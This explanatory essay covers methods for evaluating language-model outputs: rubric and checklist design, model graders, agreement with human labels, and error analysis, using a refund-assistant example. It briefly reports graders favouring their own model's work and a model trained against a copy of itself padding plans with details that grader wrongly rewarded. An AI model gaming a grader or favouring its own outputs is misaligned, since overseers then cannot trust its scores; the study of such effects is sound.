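The best-known checklist is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models respond to questions about health. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. They wrote criteria for 5,000 realistic conversations. According to TechRound, there are 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, and each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. A grader based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, decides whether the response meets each one.

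Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a free version of the test, illustrates the formula above with a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. Four criteria cover why she needs insulin (5 points), how to monitor her safety (7), her fear of needles (6) and who should set the dose (4), for a total of 22. Two more subtract points, 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly technical explanation. The sample response meets the first four and avoids both faults, so it scores 22/22. If it had also invented a clinical fact, it would have scored 14/22, or 64%. If it had ignored her fear of needles as well, it would have scored 8/22, or 36%. A single response can score below zero, but the final average can't.

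HealthBench also has shared criteria. One version of the test uses only 34 of them, on which physicians strongly agreed, across 3,671 conversations.

Doctors score surprisingly low on HealthBench. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote responses without AI averaged 0.13, while those who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models averaged 0.48. The models alone scored 0.49. In *ClinConsensus*, physicians' own answers to 285 cases met only 34% of the criteria that physicians had written, and Zheng and colleagues used this result to set their threshold of 10. Most of these doctors probably didn't give bad advice. A checklist score measures how much of the list a response covers, and a busy expert may write three correct sentences and stop. Completeness is the largest category in HealthBench, with 39% of the criteria.

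Long responses have an advantage for the same reason. Sharma and colleagues found a modest correlation between length and score, about 0.24 to 0.28, for two of the three agents they tested. They can't say how much of the correlation comes from useful information and how much from length itself. If the shop keeps adding criteria and adjusting the prompt to meet them, the refund assistant may end up sending customers page-long replies about a kettle. A criterion that limits length would help prevent this.

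OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, a successor that covers the questions clinicians ask in their own work. OpenAI selected its 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system. The benchmark's score adjusts for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). OpenAI asked physicians to answer tasks in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. They scored 0.437, much better than the doctors in the first benchmark, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the scoring both changed. OpenAI's new product for doctors scored higher than the physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's publisher also sells models, and says the results are technical evidence that can't replace clinical trials.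 OpenAI still uses the older benchmark as well, and its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists both among the tests it used for its 2026 models.

### Yes or no, or a finer scale?

Husain and Shankar argue against rating each reply from 1 to 5, which many teams prefer because it seems to give more information. They say that the difference between a 3 and a 4 varies from one annotator to the next, that annotators choose the middle to avoid a hard decision, and that the team needs a larger sample to detect a real change. To measure gradual progress, they suggest splitting a quality into parts. For example, a grader can count how many of five expected facts a reply contains instead of rating its factual accuracy.

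*ResearchRubrics* offers some evidence that model graders agree with experts more when each criterion has two possible answers instead of three. Nine experts and three model graders judged 303 reports, marking each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. The models scored 0.53 to 0.57 against the experts with three answers and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a gain of almost 20 points.

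That gain overstates the advantage of yes-or-no answers. Sharma and colleagues got the two-way figures by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", so the comparison doesn't show how people would answer a plain yes-or-no question. Merging two answers removes all the disagreements between them, so raw agreement can only go up. Random guessing also scores higher with fewer options. If all answers are equally common, it gets a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three answers and 0.50 with two, a difference of 17 points. From those baselines, the three-way verdicts get about a third of the way to perfect agreement, and the two-way verdicts about half. This rough correction suggests that yes or no is still more reliable, but by a smaller margin.

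Dropping the middle answer also left the three agents in the same order, and the gap between first and last grew slightly, from 11.1 points to 12.8.

Partial credit can still make sense. A reply that promised the money "in about a week" would hardly mislead the customer, but it would earn the same zero as one that promised it "within two days". Sharma and colleagues' three-way formula would give it half the points. The shop can get a similar effect with two criteria, one for a waiting time of roughly a week and one for the exact range. It then has to split the 2 points between them so that the waiting time doesn't count double.

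Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, asked whether model graders need a checklist. They had eight models pick the better of two responses (885 pairs) and rate single responses from 1 to 5 (250 responses). GPT-4o wrote the checklists under six different policies, which made 48 combinations of grader and checklist type. They also tried having each model grade a response ten times without a checklist, then giving it one only if its verdicts varied too much.

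In the pairwise task, using checklists selectively led to statistically significant gains in 20 of the 48 combinations, and six of the eight models did worst with no checklist. In direct scoring, selective use led to no significant gains in any of the 48. No single way of writing the checklists was best for every model and task.

Two details limit how far this applies to a team like the shop's. The models gave an overall verdict after filling in the checklist, so nobody tested whether the number of yeses is a good score. The human ratings in the direct-scoring task were also inconsistent, with correlations of only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Even a better grader can't closely match inconsistent ratings, which is Husain and Shankar's complaint about scales from 1 to 5. If the shop only wants to know which of two prompts gives better replies, it could reasonably have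 a model compare the replies in pairs, using a checklist as a guide. The shop needs to check the waiting time separately to find out how often the assistant gets it wrong.

### Faults in the list itself

Graders can agree on every answer and still produce a misleading score, because the list is bad. To find out how lists go wrong, Aich and colleagues had experts criticise 85 rubrics, some by people and some by models, and sorted the criticisms into nine kinds of fault. Three of the nine make the answers unreliable, and the shop's first draft had all three: subjective wording, facts that the grader has no means of checking, and several requirements in one criterion. The other six concern what the list measures. For the refund assistant they might look like this:

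- **Missing:** no criterion covers the question about Saturday.
- **Rigid:** the reply must contain the exact words "five to seven working days", so "5–7 working days" fails.
- **Redundant:** one criterion rewards the right waiting time and another penalises a wrong one, so a single mistake counts twice.
- **Misaligned:** the reply must offer a discount on the next order, which the policy doesn't mention.
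- **Hackable:** the reply earns points for containing at least three apologies, whether or not it solves anything.
- **Misweighted:** a polite greeting is worth more than the customer's agreement.

In one example of bad weighting, a checklist scores a memo that should recommend whether to go ahead with something. The file name, one error figure and clear headings earn 5 points each, and the recommendation earns 1. A memo with no recommendation can therefore score 15 out of 16.

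Real rubrics have this fault too. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in the 60 expert-written rubrics with the simulated panel's judgments of which criteria were essential. They could rank the criteria in 48 of the rubrics, and in 10 of those the less essential criteria carried more points. Human experts might have agreed with the original weights in some cases.

Asking a model to find such faults doesn't work very well. Aich and colleagues introduced one of eight kinds of fault at a time into the rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name it or answer "none". It was right 57% of the time, against about 11% for guessing, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier identified 75% of the faults from measurements such as the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. However, its measurements came from comparing each damaged rubric with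 the clean original, which a product team won't have.

### Finding what nobody wrote down

A missing criterion is the hardest of these faults to notice, because nothing in the results shows that it is missing. The kettle reply scored 83% on the shop's list although it ignored the question about Saturday. With that list, the assistant could have scored 100% on every chat while ignoring half of what customers asked. If the shop adds a 3-point criterion for answering the Saturday question, the same reply drops to 10 out of 15, or 67%.

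Husain and Shankar advise teams to read outputs before they write a detailed rubric, partly because reviewers who are busy with a list overlook problems outside it, and partly because their idea of a good output changes as they read. *Rubricon* offers a way to look for gaps with models alone, which Tkachenko and colleagues call negative probing. It has three steps:

1. A model receives the task and the current list, and writes the weakest plausible response that still meets every criterion.
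2. A second model call reviews that response without seeing the list, and notes concrete defects.
3. A third call turns the defects that the list doesn't cover into new criteria. It skips any that a correct response could fail just by taking a different approach.

For the kettle, assuming the customer has agreed to the refund, the weakest response that still gets full marks might be "$48.00 refunded. Allow five to seven working days. Throw the kettle away." A reviewer who has read the customer's messages would probably notice at once that it doesn't mention Saturday.

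To test the method, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked responses from eight models twice, once with the generated list and once with a list experts had written for the same task. They then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Negative probing raised the average correlation across four benchmarks, including HealthBench, from 0.362 to 0.388, while the average list grew from 24.6 criteria to 28.3. The correlation rose on all four benchmarks, and the average gain was the largest from any single step in the first round of revision. But the researchers always ran the steps in the same order, so the figures don't show how well negative probing would work by itself.

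Adding criteria can also make a list worse. In one HealthBench case, a user asks what to do about a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. *Rubricon* added a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is, or is not, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). This sensible-sounding criterion penalised a response that said "what you're describing is anaphylaxis" and favoured a vaguer one that physicians' criteria had scored lower. *Rubricon* removed it in a later step that deletes any criterion a weaker model's responses meet clearly more often than a stronger model's, as well as any that an evasive response would satisfy.

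A longer list isn't necessarily better, either. When Tkachenko and colleagues pooled five draft lists, they got about 103 criteria per task and a correlation of 0.402. Two rounds of adding and deleting criteria produced a list of about 32 and a correlation of 0.428. That is still far from ranking responses as the experts' lists do, and they recommend that human experts always review and improve the lists their system generates.

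## Can a language model be trusted to fill in the checklist?

A shop with thousands of chats a week can't ask its support staff to fill in a checklist for every reply, but a language model can do it instead, as in HealthBench. The model gives a yes or no with a plausible reason, much as a person would, so nobody can tell how often it is wrong just by reading its answers. To find out, the shop has to compare them with a person's answers to the same questions.

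### Building the grader

In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend a separate model grader for each kind of failure. They say the most common mistake is to have one grader look for too many kinds of error. A narrow grader is easier to align with human labels. The shop would first use a program for anything a program can check, such as internal customer numbers. It would then write one grader for the waiting time, another for the customer's agreement, and so on.

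This advice comes from practice more than from experiments, and many benchmarks ignore it to make fewer calls to the model. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) put around a hundred criteria for a financial report into a single prompt. They ran the same prompts three times and got the same verdict every time on 91% of the criteria. Long lists evidently don't confuse the models, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

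Each grader should receive only the parts of the trace relevant to its question. Husain and Shankar warn that extra context can make verdicts worse, and suggest removing one piece at a time to see whether agreement with human labels changes. The grader that checks the waiting time needs the final reply and the rule of five to seven working days. The grader that checks whether the customer agreed needs the customer's messages and the point in the trace where the refund call occurs.

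A grader that can only answer yes or no has to guess when evidence is missing. For example, if a logging fault leaves the refund call out of some traces, those traces won't show whether the customer agreed before the refund. The shop should let the grader answer "unknown" and pass those chats to a person. The shop should also report the share of unknowns next to the pass rate. If it drops the unknowns, and most of them are long or confused chats, the pass rate will mostly reflect the easier chats.

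The prompt also needs rules for borderline cases. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents look for flaws in proposed changes to software such as Linux, the grader must accept different wording with the same meaning, infer nothing the agent didn't write, and count partial coverage as a no. The grader chooses among five labels, which distinguish a partial answer from no answer even though both score zero. Labels like these would show the shop whether its assistant gives a wrong waiting time or omits it.

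Husain and Shankar advise starting with a powerful model, because that makes the prompt easier to develop, and then measuring how much less accurate a cheaper model is.

### Testing it on human labels

For each kind of failure, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 outputs that a trusted expert has marked pass or fail. The team splits them into three sets:

- Between 10% and 20% can go into the grader's prompt as examples.
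- Another 40% to 45% form the development set. The team runs the grader on these, reads the disagreements and changes the prompt, as often as it likes.
- The last 40% to 45% form the test set, which the team leaves alone until it has finished making changes.

The team needs a test set because every change to the prompt fits the grader a little more closely to the development examples. After twenty rounds, the grader may do well on those examples and badly on new replies. If it does much worse on the test set than on the development examples for this reason, the team has to go back to development and label a new test set, since the old one has now influenced a decision.

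Where possible, the development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. That takes more than the minimum of 100 labels. A set with 30 of each has 60 examples, so if it makes up 45% of all the labels, the team needs about 135 in total.

Failures are the hard part. If one reply in ten gives the wrong waiting time, the shop would have to label about 600 randomly chosen replies to find the 60 failures that the two sets need. With fewer, it will hardly know the grader's specificity. The model grader in the first section passed 85 of 90 good replies, so its true sensitivity probably lies between 88% and 98% (a 95% interval, by Wilson's method). It caught 5 of 10 bad replies, and here is how uncertain that 50% is, along with what more failures would do for it:

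| Bad replies in the set | Caught by the grader | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 30 | 15 | 33% to 67% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% |

Labelling another thousand good replies wouldn't narrow these intervals at all.

The shop can save time by searching for failures, for instance among replies that mention a number of days but not "five to seven". If it uses an existing grader to find bad replies, it will mostly find faults that grader already detects, and the measured specificity will be too high. The set will also contain a much higher proportion of failures than live traffic does, so its overall accuracy and kappa won't apply to live traffic. Sensitivity and specificity will still apply as long as the failures resemble real ones, and the shop can use them to correct the pass rate it reports.

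### Agreement with people, and between people

Experts also disagree with each other, so it is useful to compare how often a model agrees with a person to how often two people agree. Several benchmarks allow this comparison. In *SLR-Eval*, two reviewers checked which of the maintainers' criticisms an AI agent had found. In *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers marked free-text answers to questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Luan and colleagues used three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience. All of these reviewers and analysts answered yes or no to listed criteria.

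A fourth study, *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), asked machine-learning researchers which of two plans for the same research goal they preferred overall. One plan was written by a model before special training and the other by the same model afterwards. Three experts scored each pair.

| What the graders judged | Model and person | Person and person |
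|---|---|---|
| Criticisms of software designs (852 verdicts) | 89.9%, kappa 0.74 | 89.6%, kappa 0.75 |
| Exam answers (200 verdicts) | 89.5% and 87.0%, kappa 0.69 and 0.64 | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 |
| Financial reports (4,052 verdicts) | 84.8%, kappa 0.69 | 81.1%, kappa 0.62 |
| The better of two research plans (100 pairs) | 69.2%, kappa 0.30 | All three experts agreed on 33 pairs |

On the software designs and financial reports, a model agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, or more often. It can agree more often because a grader that usually matches the majority of experts will disagree with each expert less than the experts disagree among themselves. The exam results are less encouraging than the percentages suggest, because the model disagreed with one reviewer on 21 of the 200 verdicts and with the other on 26, while the two reviewers disagreed with each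 other on 11.

A model can have a similar rate of agreement to a person's and still make different mistakes. Both error rates for the full panel in *SLR-Eval*, which takes the majority of nine verdicts (three models, three times each), can be calculated from the paper's counts. Both reviewers said yes to 211 criteria and no to 552. The panel agreed with all 552 noes but rejected 32 of the 211 yeses. On the cases where the reviewers agreed, its specificity was therefore 100% and its sensitivity 85%. A team using such a grader could rely on its passes but would spend some time reviewing criteria it had wrongly failed.

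Luan and colleagues also compared agreement among three different models with agreement among the three analysts. The models were unanimous on 3,436 of the 4,052 verdicts. The analysts split on 17% of those, compared with 60% of the verdicts on which the models split. When both groups were unanimous, they gave the same answer 98.7% of the time. A split among models is therefore a fairly good sign that people would also disagree about the criterion, and a team with little time for human review could start there. Unanimous models can still all make the same mistake, so a few of their verdicts are worth checking too.

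Luan and colleagues had models write 14,450 criteria and applied a strict version of this test, keeping only those on which three models agreed for all ten reports on a question. Only 26% passed. More than a quarter of those got a yes for every report, so they were clear but useless for telling the reports apart.

### Why an overall preference is harder

The figures for research plans are much lower. The models matched a typical expert 69.2% of the time, but experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their votes, so a grader that always chose that plan would have done about as well. The kappa of 0.30 does indicate some agreement beyond chance. GPT-5 had the highest kappa, at 0.44, while Claude 4 Sonnet's was only 0.08.

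The experts may not have agreed much with each other either. All three agreed on 33 pairs in 100. If each had picked the trained plan at random 70% of the time, they would have agreed on about 37 (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Some experts may have given both plans the same score, which would lower the number, but I see little sign that they shared a standard a model could learn.

A similar problem appears on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) describes human preferences there as noisy and the verdicts of model graders as only weakly correlated with them.

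A grader choosing the better of two plans has to decide how much added complexity to accept for more thoroughness, and experts disagree about that. Experts in the study by Goel and colleagues found the trained model's plans sounder but less feasible, so two of them could agree on every detail and still prefer different plans. A grader can check a criterion such as "The reply gives five to seven working days" without weighing one quality against another.

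That advantage disappears if judging the criterion itself requires weighing. Goel and colleagues also had people and models mark each plan against ten criteria, and agreement was even worse than on overall preference. Individual models agreed with the majority of experts only 22% to 49% of the time when that majority said a plan met a criterion, but 89% to 98% of the time when it said the plan didn't. To meet a criterion, the relevant part of the plan also had to satisfy seven general guidelines, including a well-justified rationale and no overlooked flaws. Models agreed with each other fairly well on whether a plan covered everything the criterion asked for (kappa 0.57 to 0.63) and much less on whether its rationale was well justified (0.20 to 0.35).

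It isn't clear that the models, rather than the experts, were wrong. The experts had written instructions to be strict and to reject a plan with any relevant weakness, but Goel and colleagues report that they were generally lenient and gave credit when a plan addressed a criterion imperfectly. The models may have followed the instructions more literally.

### Lenient graders and strict ones

The most worrying figures on model graders come from *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, by AICET at the National University of Singapore. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools, and each model then judged the feedback of all 14. The models confirmed over 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

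Suppose the shop had such a grader, and 90 of every 100 replies were good. The grader would pass about 86 of the good replies and 7 or 8 of the bad ones, for a pass rate of about 94%. It would grade about 89 of the 100 replies correctly, one fewer than a grader that passes everything.

A model's general ability didn't predict how well it judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the project, reached a specificity of 53.5% but had the lowest sensitivity, 83.8%. The models tested are from 2025, and later ones may do better.

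The graders in *SLR-Eval* and in the study of research plans were too strict, while the one that marked Brazilian exams was slightly too lenient. The prompts probably explain part of this difference. The *SLR-Eval* grader had instructions to withhold credit for anything partial or implied. Goel and colleagues found that smaller models were often too lenient until they were prompted to list a plan's weaknesses first.

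How far a model can be trusted also depends on the task. To judge feedback on a faulty program, it has to find the fault itself, and if it can't, wrong feedback will look plausible. To check whether a reply says "five to seven working days", it only has to read the reply. This is another reason to write the policy into the criterion instead of asking whether the information is correct.

Santos and colleagues consider it better for a grader to err toward leniency than strictness when a benchmark ranks models. For the shop, leniency is usually worse because the grader passes replies that need fixing.

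Adding more graders helps only if their errors differ. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine verdicts agreed with each reviewer only about one percentage point more often than a single verdict did. In the programming project, a majority vote among the 14 models reduced the largest error in a model's estimated quality only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most of the graders were too lenient in the same way. AICET reduced that error to 2.8% by rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 objected. Such a veto suits lenient graders but would add more false fails if the graders were already too strict, so the shop needs to know which way its graders err before it chooses a voting rule.

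### Long answers and a model's own work

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, notes that language-model graders can favour longer outputs and outputs from their own model family. It proposes a statistical model (a Bayesian regression) that estimates such biases together with the quality of the systems being tested, and gives a margin of uncertainty for each. A team can then estimate how well its grader would agree with people if a bias were removed.

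Long outputs also tend to meet more criteria, so not all of their advantage is bias. When Goel and colleagues trained a model to score well on checklists, its plans became much longer, which they attributed both to grader bias and to longer plans meeting more criteria. They penalised plans over 750 words. The shop can run a simpler check by taking the labelled replies that the expert failed and seeing whether the grader passes more of the long ones. With 30 to 50 failures, though, this check will detect only a large difference.

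Grades in the same study also give some idea of how models treat their own work. Three models graded plans for machine-learning research, and the table shows the percentage of criteria that each grader considered met:

| Plans written by | Graded by Claude 4 Sonnet | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Graded by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 |
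| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29.4 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.1 | 44.7 | 24.6 |

All three graders put GPT-5's plans first, so they probably were the best. But GPT-5 scored its own plans 15 points above the next model's, while the other two graders put the gap at 6 or 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its own plans level with those of Claude Opus 4.1, which the other graders placed 3 to 5 points ahead. GPT-5 gave GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, almost the same score as Claude did, so there is no clear sign that graders favour other models from their own developer. The pattern fits graders preferring their own plans, though a grader might also be better at recognising strengths that its own plans have.

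There is therefore disagreement about whether a team can use the same model for the feature and the grader. Husain and Shankar say it is usually fine. They acknowledge the research on self-preference, but argue that the grader has a different, much narrower task and that what matters is how well it agrees with human labels. If it agrees poorly, the team can try another model.

Santos and colleagues went further than most by using one model, Sabiá-4, to write the criteria, grade the answers and compete as one of the 21 candidates, which they list as a threat to validity. But the criteria came from official answers, and they found no systematic leniency towards any of the five model families covered by their check against human reviewers.

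Husain and Shankar's argument seems right for a shop that wants to know how often one assistant gives a wrong waiting time. It is weaker when the shop compares assistants built on different models, because a grader could look accurate on labelled replies from the current assistant and still favour replies from its own model. To rule this out, the shop should label replies from every candidate and calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each.

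Repeated tuning is a further risk. Goel and colleagues trained a model using a fixed copy of itself as the grader. The copy's scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps, scores from a stronger outside grader, Claude 4 Sonnet, no longer showed the improvement on some guidelines. The model's plans had begun to include superfluous details that the copy may have wrongly rewarded. A weak grader from another family might have made the same mistake, so this result doesn't settle the dispute. A shop that rewrites its assistant's prompt every week to raise its scores from the same grader is doing something similar on a small scale, and should have a person label some new replies from time to time.

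### Repairing the grader

When the grader and the expert disagree, somebody should read the reply and both verdicts before changing anything. Husain and Shankar advise doing this by hand at first, because software that rewrites prompts automatically can't notice a missing document or a wrong label. For the refund assistant, the cause might be any of these:

- The criterion doesn't cover the case. A reply promises the money "in about a week", which the expert passes and the grader fails. The shop has to decide whether that is good enough and write the decision into the criterion.
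- The label is wrong. The expert passed "five to seven days" without noticing that the policy says working days.
- The grader lacks something it needs. It fails a reply for issuing a refund without the customer's agreement because it never received the customer's messages.

If a criterion changes, the expert has to recheck the labels it affects. When the expert reconsiders only the cases where the grader disagreed, the labels will drift towards the grader's verdicts, and any error that both made will stay. Rechecking a few cases where they agreed, with the grader's verdict hidden, guards against this.

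In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) investigated what better criteria can achieve, using a 21-question checklist that experts had written for other experts. The checklist covers how well a scientific paper reports a certain type of statistical analysis. Five models answered the questions for 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder, and the researchers compared their answers with existing human ones. Average accuracy ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the question.

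One of the bad questions asked whether a paper gave the size of each group "for all models tested". The language models tended to answer yes once they found the sizes for one statistical model, while the human raters wanted them for every model. The researchers split it into one question about the final model and another about all the models. Another bad question asked for information about the distribution of the variables, and the language models accepted basic descriptive statistics, so the researchers rewrote it to name the kinds of test that count. They deleted four questions that remained too ambiguous.

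Agreement among the five models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa between the best model, GPT-5 mini, and the human rater rose from 0.52 to 0.73.

Clearer wording may not explain all of that gain. Deleting the questions that cause the most trouble raises the average by itself. The researchers also had to use human answers to the old questions in place of answers to the new ones, which could have moved the result either way. They had revised the list using disagreements on these same papers, so the papers were development data. Kappa was also about 0.60 on papers about two new topics, which suggests that the revised list works elsewhere, but they didn't test the old list on those papers.

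Deleting a question removes a check, and kappa doesn't measure that loss. One of the four deleted questions was whether a paper plots the average course of each group for every model, and the revised list no longer covers this. If the shop dropped its criterion on whether the customer agreed because the grader kept getting it wrong, its agreement figures would improve, but it would stop noticing refunds that nobody had agreed to.

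It would be better to keep the criterion and have a person judge it. Van der Kuil and colleagues suggest a similar division of work, with models answering the well-specified questions and people the ambiguous ones. When they ranked papers using only the questions on which models and people had agreed most, the models' rankings were fairly similar to people's (correlations of about 0.58 to 0.93), partly because the questions had been chosen for agreement. With the questions that had caused the most disagreement, some correlations were close to zero or negative.

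## What does human review find, and how reliable is it?

The member of staff who noticed the unanswered question about Saturday found it through open reading, in which a reviewer goes through traces and notes anything that seems wrong, including faults nobody has named yet. In structured rating, people answer a fixed question about a chosen set of outputs, such as whether the reply gives the right waiting time, to learn how common or how bad a known fault is. Anthropic lists the two as separate methods. Reading traces gives a sense of how an agent fails but seldom produces firm numbers, while studies with trained raters produce numbers but are slow and expensive. The shop has to start with open reading because it can't ask raters about a fault it hasn't found.

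### Error analysis on the refund assistant

Teams usually organise open reading as error analysis, in which they write free-form notes on traces, sort the notes into groups and count them. *AI Evals* recommends a pool of about 100 varied traces. Someone who knows the customers should read the first 30 without help from a model, because a model's early guesses can bias the reader.

For the refund assistant, the reviewer would be the head of support, who writes a line or two about anything that would bother a customer. The notes describe the problem but not its cause, which only matters once the shop has decided what to fix. They also cover problems that aren't the model's fault. If the assistant says a replacement has shipped but gives no tracking link, that goes in the notes even if the assistant has no way to look one up. In a long trace, the reviewer can stop at the first problem, since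 early mistakes often cause later ones.

Suppose 14 of the 30 traces have a fault. The head of support sorts the notes into groups:

| Group | Traces | A typical note |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores part of the customer's message | 5 | "Never answered about Saturday" |
| Gives the wrong waiting time | 3 | "Promised two days" |
| Asks for something it already has | 3 | "Wanted the order number again" |
| Hands over to a person without saying when they will reply | 2 | "Customer asked twice if anyone was there" |
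| Gives no tracking link | 1 | "Says it shipped, no link" |

A model can suggest groups at this stage, but a person has to check them. Husain and Shankar warn that a model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although one is a crash and the other is slowness. In the shop's case, a model might merge the first and third groups because both involve overlooking what the customer wrote. The shop could probably fix the first by changing the prompt, but the third may come from code that doesn't pass the order number to the model.

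The counts are only a rough guide to where to start. Even if the 30 traces were a random sample, 5 out of 30 would fit a true rate anywhere from 7% to 34%, and the sample isn't random if the shop chose the traces for variety. If the reader stops at the first fault in each trace, the counts will also be too low for later faults, such as faults in the waiting time, which is usually in the last message.

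After the first 30 traces, a model can search the rest for similar faults, and the head of support accepts or rejects each suggestion. The reading stops when new traces reveal no new kind of fault and don't change any existing group. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

### Criteria drift

A reviewer's idea of a good output changes as they read. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build graders and called this change "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. A model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to set criteria and mark outputs good or bad, while a tool turned the criteria into automatic checks. Shankar later co-wrote *AI Evals*, so that guide's advice on criteria drift isn't independent of this study.

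Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to work out what the rule against hashtags was for. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

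Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out their criteria by grading them. In their study, seven participants had a tool suggest criteria before they graded anything, and one of them later said that the tool should make everybody look at 20 outputs first.

A rubric fixed too early therefore preserves the reviewers' first guesses and focuses their attention on them. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support agent that passes refunds to a human, as the policy requires. Every chat would pass a checklist item based on that policy, because the agent always hands the case over. A reviewer would have to read several chats to realise how frustrating customers find the process.

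Criteria drift isn't always an improvement. The participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have learned that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. If the head of support starts to pass replies that promise the money "in about a week", the shop should ask whether those replies would mislead a customer, however often the assistant writes them.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare graders to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their study can't establish this, because its nine participants worked for less than an hour, mostly on a task somebody else had chosen. The criteria of a head of support who has applied the same refund policy for years might drift less. But a new model or prompt will lead to new kinds of mistakes, so some drift is likely to return.

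### How many traces to read, and which ones

If a fault affects a share r of all traces, a single random trace is free of it with probability 1 − r, and n random traces are all free of it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ:

| Share of traces with the fault | 30 traces | 100 traces | 300 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
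| 5% | 79% | 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Someone who reads 30 random traces will almost certainly come across a fault that affects one chat in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one chat in a hundred. Even someone who reads 100 traces will miss the rarer fault more than a third of the time. So when the head of support stops learning anything new, the shop has probably found the common faults but may well have missed some rare ones.

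The same formula shows how high the fault rate could be even when a sample contains no faults. Suppose the shop reads 100 random traces and finds no refund of the wrong amount. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would still contain no wrong refunds about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The shop therefore can't confidently rule out a rate of 3%, which would mean 150 wrong refunds in a week of 5,000 chats. In general, finding no faults in n traces leaves open a rate of up to about 3/n.

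Random reading is a slow way to find rare faults, so teams also choose some traces on purpose. In clustered sampling, software groups traces by similarity and the reviewer reads a few from each group. This helps find unusual requests, but the groups depend on how the software measures similarity. The sample also overrepresents small groups. Suppose 4,500 of last week's 5,000 chats were plain refund requests, and the other 500 also mentioned a deadline such as a birthday. The shop reads 50 of each and finds 2 bad replies among the plain requests and 20 among those with a deadline. The failure rate in the sample is 22%, but weighting each group by its share of all chats gives an estimated overall rate of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%.

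Flagged sampling starts with traces that an automated grader has failed, or that stand out in some way, such as very long chats. The grader will mostly flag faults it was designed to detect, and a long chat may just have a talkative customer. If 30 of 60 flagged traces are bad, the shop has learned how often the flag is right, but not how often the assistant fails across all chats.

Complaints are also biased. According to Anthropic, user feedback is sparse, comes from people who choose to give it, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong. Customers also have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, such as receiving $84 when they were owed $48.

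*AI Evals* advises teams to start with the more exploratory methods and rely more on flags and complaints as they learn what to look for, but to keep some random traces in every batch. Only the random traces can reveal a fault that existing signals miss.

### How to run a rating study

Once the shop has a list of faults, it can choose raters to check a set of replies for them. Husain and Shankar advise against outsourcing this work to a labelling firm, because outsiders don't know the product and lack the unwritten knowledge of experienced staff. They make exceptions for mechanical tasks, such as spotting phone numbers, and for outsiders with the right expertise. AnkiHub, for example, hired fourth-year medical students to check its system's medical content.

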